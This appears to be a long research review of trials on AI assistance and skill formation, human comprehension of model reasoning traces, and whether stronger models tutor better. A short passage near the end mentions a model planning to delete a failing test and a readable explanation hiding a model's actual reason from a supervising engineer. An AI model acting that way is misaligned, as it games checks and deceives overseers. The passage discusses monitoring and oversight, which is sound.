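Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct code for both tasks. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes that the participants knew the quiz was coming.

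The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people per group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the loss could be small or very large. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the control group didn't.

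The biggest gap was in questions about finding errors, possibly because the control group dealt with more errors while coding. In the screen recordings, the typical control participant ran into three errors and the typical AI user ran into one. Many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to sort out the misunderstanding before they could continue. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from exploratory analysis rather than a comparison the researchers had planned.

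Shen and Tamkin's study design may have biased the results against AI. They cut the number of tasks from five to two, partly because AI users were finishing more tasks and so encountering more concepts. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also removed one way AI could help developers learn on the job, by letting them get through more work in a day.

Barcaui (2025) tested people after a much longer delay. In Fan's summary of that trial, 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means, and took a surprise test 45 days later. Because the test was a surprise, nobody could cram for it. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

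### A gain, and a trial with no difference

Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. The people who'd had the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. This result contradicts the general claim that access to a chatbot makes people learn less.

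A 2025 trial with 117 participants, led by a different researcher named Fan, tested ChatGPT in essay writing. ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply it. Records of their work showed that people with ChatGPT checked their own progress less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". With a sample this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in learning.

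| Trial | People and task | Model | Comparator | Unaided test | With the model | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 students across all groups; school mathematics | GPT-4 | Textbook and ordinary materials | Exam after practice | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same trial | GPT-4 with hints and teachers' input | Same | Same | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable deficit |
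| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers; new programming library | GPT-4o | Same tasks and web search, no AI | Immediate | No significant time saving | About 15 percentage points lower |
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 adults; fractions | GPT-5 | Practice without AI | Immediate | More correct answers | 57% against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 adults; fractions | GPT-5 | Practice without AI | Immediate | More correct answers | 71% against 77% |
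| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 adults; reading | GPT-5 | Practice without AI | Immediate | More correct answers | 76% against 89% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people; supervised test | AI assistant | No access | After use, and a week later | – | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Essay trial | 117 people; essay writing | ChatGPT | No ChatGPT | After the essay | Better essays | No detectable difference in knowledge |
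| Barcaui | 120 people; coursework | ChatGPT | Traditional study | Surprise test after 45 days | – | 11 percentage points lower |

The figures in the last column aren't all on the same scale, so ranking the trials by them would be a mistake. Bastani's 17% is relative to the control group's score, so if the control group averaged 50 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.5. Barcaui's 11 is a difference in percentage points, and Contractor and Reyes's 0.27 depends on how widely people's scores varied.

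### Why the results differ

The timing of the test doesn't explain why some results are positive and others negative. Contractor and Reyes tested people after a week and found that most of the gain remained, while Barcaui tested people after 45 days and found a loss. But the two trials also differed in their participants, tasks and comparators, so they are weak evidence that the delay caused the difference.

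How long people use a model could also matter. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether months of daily use would add to the harm or whether people would adapt. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no statistically significant difference by the length of the intervention or the type of task. This is weak evidence that neither matters, because the studies varied in many other ways that make such differences hard to detect.

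What the control group did explains more of the difference between trials. In most of the trials that found a loss, the control group was doing something useful. Shen and Tamkin's developers solved the same tasks with web search. Liu's control participants practised the same fractions and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, the control group got no help with its mathematics problems. People who read help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, against 1.85% for the control group. Their gain was not statistically significantly different from that of people who read help written by human tutors. ChatGPT's advantage was over no help, so it doesn't contradict the losses in the other trials.

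What people asked the model for probably matters most. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they scored 65% on the test. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was gone. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

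| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code, and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
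| Asked only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who pasted in the model's code scored 39%, while those who also asked questions about it afterwards scored 86%. The two groups worked in much the same way until the questions started. Copying the code out by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, so spending longer on the code does not by itself explain the gap. But the 86% is an average of two people who chose to ask questions rather than being assigned to, and they may have been better or more curious programmers. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, but they may well have been lost from the start.

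Liu's experiment shows how large this kind of bias can be. The 12% of the AI group who reported not using the assistant scored 89% on the test, 12 points above the control group. If they didn't use the assistant, it can't have taught them anything, so they were most likely unusually able or determined. People who asked for hints and people who asked for answers differed by 11 points, and a similar difference in ability or determination could explain that whole gap. The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, which is somewhat reassuring, but the pretest had only three easy problems and can't have distinguished well between people who were good at fractions and people who were very good.

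### The help people are given and the thinking they do

Most explanations of these results are about how much of the thinking people did themselves, which randomly assigning a chatbot doesn't settle.

Fan writes Z for the help the experimenter assigns, and A for the division of thinking that results when a person uses that help. A has several parts, because a task involves planning, producing something, keeping track of progress, checking and correcting. A student solving a quadratic might choose the method herself, let the chatbot do the algebra, then check the answer by substituting it into the equation. Another student might decide which problems to send and when to stop but leave everything else to the chatbot, so that she is fully in charge of her homework while doing almost none of the thinking.

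Most of the trials randomise a simple version of Z, whether people have access to a model. Bastani's trial also randomised the kind of help, by giving some students GPT Base and others GPT Tutor. In Fan's review of the evidence, three trials randomised the kind of help and none randomised A. So Bastani's trial shows that GPT Base lowered exam scores, but not that they fell because students did less of the thinking. That is the most natural explanation, and the chat logs support it, but the wrong answers in those logs could also explain the lower scores.

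Experimenters probably can't randomise A directly, because they can tell people to ask only for explanations, or make them attempt a problem before help appears, but can't make them think about what they read. The best approach is probably to vary the help at random and measure how people use it, such as how long they work before asking and whether they check the reply. Even then, linking those measurements to later scores requires assumptions about why people behaved as they did.

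A school or employer that gives everyone a chatbot without telling them how to use it is doing roughly what Shen and Tamkin did in their trial, so the relevant number is the average effect of access, including the effect on people who paste in code without reading it. A developer choosing how to use the chatbot needs to know what would happen if she asked for explanations, and she can't learn that from an average over everyone's habits. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which write and run code with little human involvement, but their trial tested only a chat assistant.

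### An experiment that put a price on help

The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* was designed to influence how much people relied on help. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They took an unaided test for about 8 minutes, spent 20 minutes on more puzzles with or without help available, then took another unaided test like the first. The analysis included 124 of the 150 people recruited.

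Each solved puzzle earned a point, worth a small amount of money. During the middle phase, one group could buy the correct place of an object for 0.1 points, a second group could buy it for 0.18 points, and a third group couldn't get help. Learning five places was enough to solve a puzzle, because only one place was left for the last object. A person who bought all five would therefore keep 0.5 points at the low price and 0.1 points at the high price.

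The helper was a simple simulation that was always right, not a language model. It gave locations without reasons, so it could teach people little about solving the next puzzle. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing practice with answers, and can't show what people learn from a good explanation.

The experiment randomized only the price and availability of help, so only comparisons between the three groups are causal. People made an average of 6.7 requests at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. Between the first test and the last, performance rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if cheap help interfered with practice. But the difference in requests, and the difference in improvement between the groups with no help and cheap help, are significant only on a one-sided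 test at the 10% level. That is much more lenient than the usual standard, so either difference could be due to chance.

The evidence of a difference in speed was stronger. On the last test, people who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who'd had none, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Cheap help may have slowed people down, but the researchers excluded eight people whose own account of their AI use didn't match the logs. This could happen only in the groups that had help, and such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

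The researchers also wanted to know whether thinking before asking made a difference. Accuracy and speed are both imperfect signs of skill, and people can trade one for the other, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each person's latent ability, a hidden level of skill that shows up in both. In simplified form, the model is

accuracy = average + ability + noise

log(response time) = average − ability + noise

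final ability = initial ability + change

change = α₀ + α₁ × initial ability + α₂ × solo share + noise

The first two lines apply to both unaided tests. Solo share is the fraction of a person's time in the middle phase that she spent on puzzles before asking for help. It is 100% if she never asked.

Ability rose by about 0.67 on the model's standardised scale for a person with average initial ability and average solo share. People who started lower tended to gain more. People who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved slightly more (α₂ = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The number of requests, used in place of solo share, had practically no relation to improvement. Taken at face value, this means asking for help does little harm if a person seriously attempts the puzzle first.

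The data don't fully support that reading. The interval for α₂ only just excludes zero, and when the researchers added the assigned groups to the model, it included zero (−0.017 to 0.245). The version with solo share predicted the scores of people it hadn't been fitted to only modestly better than the version with requests did. And 75 of the 124 people never asked for help, including 33 of the 82 who could have, so most of the sample had a solo share of 100%. Much of the estimate therefore depends on comparing people who asked with people who didn't.

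The researchers accept that this association isn't causal. People chose how long to work before asking, and adjusting for initial ability doesn't remove other differences between them, such as how much they enjoy logic puzzles.

In principle, the researchers could use the random price to estimate how asking sooner affects learning, a method economists call instrumental variables. But the price had only a weak effect on requests, so the estimate would be very uncertain with a sample this size. The method also assumes that the price affects learning only by changing how soon people ask, and a high price might affect it in other ways, for example by making people more careful with each puzzle.

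### Ten years of mathematics practice

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the largest had about a thousand participants. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) tracks ordinary study, using records of 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online platform for practising mathematics. The students ranged from Grade 5, at about age ten, to college algebra.

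The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem on ALEKS requires her to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which made it much harder to hand over. If students had started giving their work to chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The researchers estimated

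log(time) = topic + quarter + β × word problem × quarters since ChatGPT

The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affected both types of problem at once, such as a change to the platform. For college students, β was −0.0284, which over eleven quarters multiplies the time by e^(−0.0284 × 11), or about 0.73, a fall of 27%. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Before ChatGPT, college and high-school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall doesn't continue an earlier trend.

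It is unlikely that students had learned, perhaps from chatbots, to solve word problems faster on their own. In a college placement test on the same platform, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems in unsupervised sessions, but not in supervised ones.

The evidence on learning is much more limited, because it comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests, not the 3.2 million interactions. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%.

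The fall in supervised test scores and the rise in unsupervised ones could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can readily explain both. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher on it, whatever they learned beforehand. Supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, which would make word problems harder. The placement-test records on learning begin only in mid-2020, so the years before ChatGPT in this comparison are pandemic years. AI use during study is still a good candidate to explain at least part of the fall, particularly since Bastani's trial found a similar pattern, but the higher unsupervised scores add little evidence for it.

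The study-time records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got the questions wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Another large observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI in a person's practice predicted smaller gains in skill for people who seemed to use AI instead of practising, but not for people who seemed to use it alongside practice. Yao also matched the users to the entry lists of two major programming contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with people who used AI alongside practice getting into these contests and people who used it as a substitute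 being kept out. Here too, people chose their own habits, and stronger programmers may be more inclined to keep practising.

ALEKS and Codeforces can provide this kind of evidence because they have built-in tests or contests. General-purpose chatbots, where much of students' AI use now happens, lack these. Fan found no study of meaningful scale that links each person's conversations with such a chatbot to that person's later unaided performance.

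## Do people understand a model's written reasoning when they read it?

A reasoning trace can include what a finished explanation usually leaves out, such as the approaches the model tried first and how it checked its answer. That might make it good teaching material, but the model doesn't write it for a learner. In the few studies that have shown people raw traces, readers found them tiring and often misjudged what the model was doing. None of those studies tested whether readers could solve new problems afterwards, so they can't show how much people learn from a trace.

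### How models come to write traces

Researchers first used traces to get better answers from models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts how, in 2022, Wei and colleagues popularized prompting language models for step-by-step solutions, which substantially improved their performance on many reasoning tasks. STaR, a method from the same year, used the steps as training data. Researchers have a model write traces for a set of problems, train it on the traces that lead to the correct final answer, and repeat. Today's reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the ones that succeeded.

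This training mostly rewards a correct final answer, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). Suppose a model solves x² − 6x + 5 = 0 twice and gets the right solutions, 1 and 5, both times. One attempt completes the square in three clear lines. The other repeats itself, abandons two approaches and does the decisive step without writing it down. Both earn the same reward. Traces are mostly in ordinary language because the model first learned from text that people wrote, but rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep them readable.

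Text that is good for training a model can be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models to answer questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of training text: raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Human readers liked the program's traces best, but those traces gave some of the lowest accuracy.

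Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its raw trace. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison because the companies' APIs return only summaries. Companies may do this because summaries are much shorter and easier to follow, or because a rival could train its own model on the full traces, which in Bhambri's experiments were usually better for that purpose than summaries. These reasons are inferences, and there may be others. A student using one of these products sees a summary instead of the trace, and the summary may omit a step she needed or make a messy search look orderly.

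### What counts as legible

Researchers define "legibility" in several ways, and Roytburg and colleagues list some of the earlier definitions. Emmons and colleagues define it as whether a person can read and follow a model's written reasoning, but they estimate this with an AI judge. Jose also uses an AI judge, which looks for meaningless text. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by how well a weaker checker can reject bad answers from a stronger model. Roytburg and colleagues add transfer utility, which is how often a weaker model reaches the right answer when given part of the reasoning.

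These definitions can give different results for the same text. Suppose a trace goes straight from x² − 6x + 5 = 0 to (x − 3)² = 4. A mathematics teacher follows this easily, and an AI judge that checks for gibberish finds none, but a student who has never completed the square can't follow it. If the trace instead has (x − 3)² = 5, it reads just as smoothly, and only a reader who works through the algebra will notice the error.

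Here, legibility means how easily a given reader can follow and use a reasoning trace, so the same trace can be legible to the teacher but not to the student. An AI judge can grade thousands of traces cheaply, but it may fill in missing steps from its own knowledge and overrate a trace that a beginner couldn't follow. Its ratings need checking against readers like those who will use the text.

### How long a trace takes to read

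Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average, and NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. A token is a piece of text, often a whole word or part of one. If a token is about 0.75 English words and an adult reads 238 words a minute, the reading times are

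686 × 0.75 / 238 ≈ 2 minutes

5,716 × 0.75 / 238 ≈ 18 minutes

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites even longer traces, averaging over 15,000 tokens, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics questions. A trace of that length would take about 47 minutes to read at the same speed.

These times are lower bounds on how long it takes to understand the traces. The assumed reading speed is for ordinary prose, and most people read algebra more slowly. They also reread earlier lines or stop to work something out. One of Felder's participants described reading a raw trace as "mainly scrolling endlessly and going up and down constantly".

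A student could solve several equations in the 18 minutes she takes to read one trace, so it is fairer to compare reading a trace with practice than with doing nothing.

A short trace isn't necessarily better. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of a trace that contains only the statement that the answer is 5. It takes a second to read but contains no reasoning to learn from.

### Following the reasoning

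Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to rate their four kinds of text. They recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind. Each person saw five questions with the model's answer and the reasoning, then rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the task had been, also from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's correct traces |
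|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Readers clearly preferred the other texts to the raw traces. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people who read raw traces still leaned slightly towards saying they understood. The study measured how well people felt they understood, and didn't check whether they were right. Learners often misjudge how well they understand, as the experiment with painters' styles showed, and a tidy summary could easily leave a reader overconfident. The questions were also simple, so the ratings may not carry over to hard mathematics. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, appears to report the same human study, so it doesn't count as a second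 confirmation.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave people questions with right and wrong answers. They wanted to know whether a reader can tell which earlier sentences in a trace led the model to write a later one. To find the true answer, they deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. In their definition, a later sentence depends on an earlier one if

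M(question, all earlier sentences) ≉ M(question, all earlier sentences except that one)

M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could change the result. A second model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, with 2 or less counting as a change and 8 or more as no change.

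Levy and colleagues tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence in a model's written reasoning affected a later one. They used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school mathematics problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which affected the later sentence. People chose the right one 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

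In one of their examples, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without it, the model began the next sentence differently. Most readers would probably pick the sentence that restates the problem, because it contains the number 60, but the model could still get that number from the original problem. A reader who gets this test question wrong may still have understood the mathematics perfectly.

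People's scores also depended on the model: they got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, so people probably weren't choosing at random. They may have been reading the trace as an argument and picking the sentence a human writer would have relied on.

The deletion method also probably misses some dependencies, because traces repeat themselves a lot. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model uses the fact. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can't work out how a model produced its text just by reading it. It measured how well people understood the model's process, not their trust or learning.

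Felder and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension in the everyday sense. Their 18 participants each read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as raw text and two in interactive displays that grouped and summarised the steps. The participants then described the model's strategy, and two researchers graded the descriptions from 0 (insufficient) to 2 (complete) without knowing which format each person had seen. The median grade was 1 for raw text and 1.5 for each display. When people estimated how much of a raw trace the model had spent checking and refining its work, they were typically off by 14.6 percentage points. The typical error was 0.3 points with the displays, but these showed the correct share, so people only had to read it off.

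When the same readers had the raw trace, 17 of 18 correctly judged whether the model's final answer was right. The problems were easy enough for people to check on their own, so this doesn't show that the traces helped. One problem came down to subtracting 1410 from 1422, yet 88.3% of the steps in its trace were checking and refinement. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second of four phases. A learner who knew where that point was could have stopped reading there without missing much.

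### Agreeing with the model

Reading a model's reasoning can change what people do even if they don't learn from it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw an AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision, initial or final. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, one paragraph of it, or a longer version with three separate arguments.

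In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI had the same information, a rating for the candidate's education and one for experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. They also designed the task so that people with the rating were more accurate than the AI and people without it were less accurate. In Schut and colleagues' terms, personality fit was in H − M, the knowledge that people have and the machine doesn't.

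People agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning. In the second half, their final decisions matched its recommendation 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but only by 16.2 for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one.

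Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew. The higher agreement with the AI in the second half supports this, because the AI was missing the most important rating. The smaller gains are weaker evidence, because they may come partly from people starting out more accurate. Chen and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea, and this left them less room to improve.

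The participants didn't read raw traces either. A model had rewritten the AI's reasoning as a short first-person account that supported the final decision. Many commercial products show something similar, but a raw trace full of doubts and reversals might affect readers differently. Some of Felder's participants said that the model's repeated checks made them doubt it more. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, or 1,200 a minute, about five times the reading speed assumed above. The animation was meant to make sure that people read the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that they did.

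The experiment measured trust, in the form of agreement, and how well people used their own information. It didn't measure learning, because participants got no feedback on their decisions and no later test without the AI. It also didn't test whether they understood the reasoning. One paragraph of reasoning raised agreement about as much as three did. People may have responded to the mere presence of reasons, or the first reason may have been enough to persuade them.

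### Finding the mistakes

A reader who can find a mistake in a piece of reasoning has probably understood at least that part of it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 people could find mistakes in an AI's moral reasoning about everyday situations. Each person saw a picture, a description of the situation, the AI's verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning had no errors, and the researchers had edited the rest to leave out a key step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

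People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning without errors, so some of the correct flags were probably lucky guesses. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read reasoning without errors. This doesn't prove that missing the error caused the trust, because someone who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for a mistake.

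People also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. They did so 40.5% of the time when it used words like "definitely" and "clearly", compared with 50.4% when it used words like "might" and "perhaps". These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest when the error was a missing step. Confident wording barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

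A missing step is probably the worst of the three errors for a learner. She can ask about a contradiction if she notices it, but she may not discover that a step is missing until she tries a similar problem alone. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in reasoning from six AI models. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people leave out obvious steps too, but omitting a step that one reader finds obvious can leave another unable to follow the reasoning.

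AI judges have the same weakness. The six models caught between 30% and 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In one comparison, replacing a general question with a list of error types raised the share of missing steps caught from 31% to 79%, with no more false alarms. So a trace that passes an AI judge's legibility test might fail if the researcher worded the instructions differently.

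In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to each check ten short solutions to school mathematics problems. When the solutions were shown as plain text, students correctly judged 73.5% of them as right or wrong. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average.

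Finding the faulty step is a better test because it's much harder to do by luck. The students found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% of the time with an interactive diagram of the same solution, so the format of an explanation can make a big difference even when its content stays the same. They took about 65 seconds per solution with plain text and 58 with the diagram, a difference that could be due to chance.

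Students reading plain text still missed about a third of the faulty steps, even though the problems were well below their level and the solutions were polished and only four to seven steps long. Errors in a long raw trace on unfamiliar mathematics are probably harder to find, though neither Zhou nor Park tested that. Both studies measured whether people could spot errors, which is one part of comprehension, and Park's also measured trust, but neither tested learning. Searching for mistakes may be useful practice, as Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest, but these students didn't take a later test that could show whether they had learned from it.

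### Readable and faithful

A model's written reasoning can be easy to read without describing how the model got its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, even if they understand every sentence.

Faithfulness is hard to establish. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) applies three standard checks to the traces that reasoning models write when they choose between answers after seeing only the options. The models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they wrote a trace first. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted a clue among the options, such as a duplicate, the traces mentioned it. Although the traces passed all three checks, the researchers treat them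 only as "soft evidence" of what the models were doing.

That caution is sensible, because a trace could pass the second check even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Suppose a student copies the solutions 1 and 5 from the back of a textbook, then writes out a neat derivation. A reader could predict her answer from the derivation, even though she didn't use it to get the answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still teach something true. A model might answer 1 and 5 because it saw many similar equations in training, then write out how to complete the square. If the method is correct, a student who learns it can solve the next equation herself, regardless of how the model found its answer. In the sprint problem, by contrast, the remark about breaking the problem down affected what the model wrote next but contains no mathematics to learn.

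Faithfulness matters much more to someone supervising a model. For instance, an engineer approving a change to security software needs to know whether the stated reason led to the change. If it didn't, a sound and readable explanation could hide the actual reason.

Monitoring a trace for bad behaviour is different from learning from it. A monitor, which is often another model, looks for signs that a system is doing something it shouldn't, such as planning to delete a test that its program fails. It can catch that plan without understanding the program well enough to fix it. Traces that are easy to monitor may therefore still be too long or too full of gaps for a student to learn from, and people won't necessarily learn less from a model's traces when they become harder to monitor.

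## Do stronger models make better teachers?

Stronger models, meaning those better at solving problems, probably teach better on average, partly because weaker ones get more of the material wrong. But once a model can reliably do the problems it is teaching, there is little evidence that making it stronger helps people learn more. In an experiment with more than two thousand students, the most expensive model didn't produce the largest gains. Newer, larger and more expensive models are often stronger, but not always.

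### What strength might add

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its students have less to unlearn. It can probably also explain an idea in more ways. A student who can't follow the algebra for completing the square might understand a drawing of a square with a corner missing. A stronger model should also be better at finding where she went wrong. If she expands (x − 3)² as x² + 9, a tutor has to work through her algebra to notice that she forgot the middle term.

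On the other hand, a model may leave out steps that are trivial for it, and missing steps were the most common error that Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six models. Human experts often have a similar problem. They find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, which is called the curse of knowledge. Training may make the problem worse in models, because it mostly rewards them for correct answers or for replies that users like, and a user stuck on homework may well prefer a full solution to a hint.

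These arguments don't contradict each other, because the claim that stronger models teach better can mean different things. It can mean that better solvers produce more learning on average, that a good solver needs nothing else to be a good teacher, or that teaching improves as fast as solving. One excellent solver that teaches badly disproves the second claim but hardly affects the first.

### Students assigned to different models

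The best evidence comes from testing what people can do alone after learning from models of different strengths. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. It split the AI group among 13 tutors, each a combination of a model and a reasoning setting. The study ran in summer 2026, and the analysis covers 2,383 students.

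Students each took a mathematics or verbal test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. They spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes, then were assigned to spend an hour with an AI tutor by text chat, with a human tutor by video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. They then took a second test without help. Former exam writers had written new questions for both tests, so the questions couldn't have been in the models' training data. The researchers varied which test came first.

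Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with the videos (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than the AI tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points in the humans' favour to 1.0 in the AI's. That whole interval is well within the study's 4.1-point limit for treating the two as equivalent. The result for the verbal test alone was inconclusive.

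More expensive models didn't consistently produce larger gains, though price is a rough guide to a model's strength. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 a session, more than any other tutor. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average gain for less money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. The cheapest tutor, at about 7 cents a session, was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. It was one of six models that passed a test of equivalence with human tutors. A different tutor had the highest average in each of the exam's seven areas, so probably none was much better than the rest.

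The experiment is too small to rank the tutors, though. The equivalence limit was a quarter of a standard deviation, so one standard deviation of the gains was about 16.4 points. There were 2,135 sessions with AI tutors, or about 164 per tutor if they were evenly split. The 95% interval for the difference between two tutors would then extend about

1.96 × 16.4 × √(2 / 164) ≈ 3.5 points

on either side of the estimate. Adjusting for first-test scores narrows it somewhat. Even so, one model could add 6 points and another 9 without the experiment reliably telling them apart. The equivalence tests for single tutors are also generous, since they allow a shortfall of up to 4 points when human tutoring added only about 7 in total. And new models joined the study as they became available, so students who had early models and students who had late ones weren't a fully randomised comparison.

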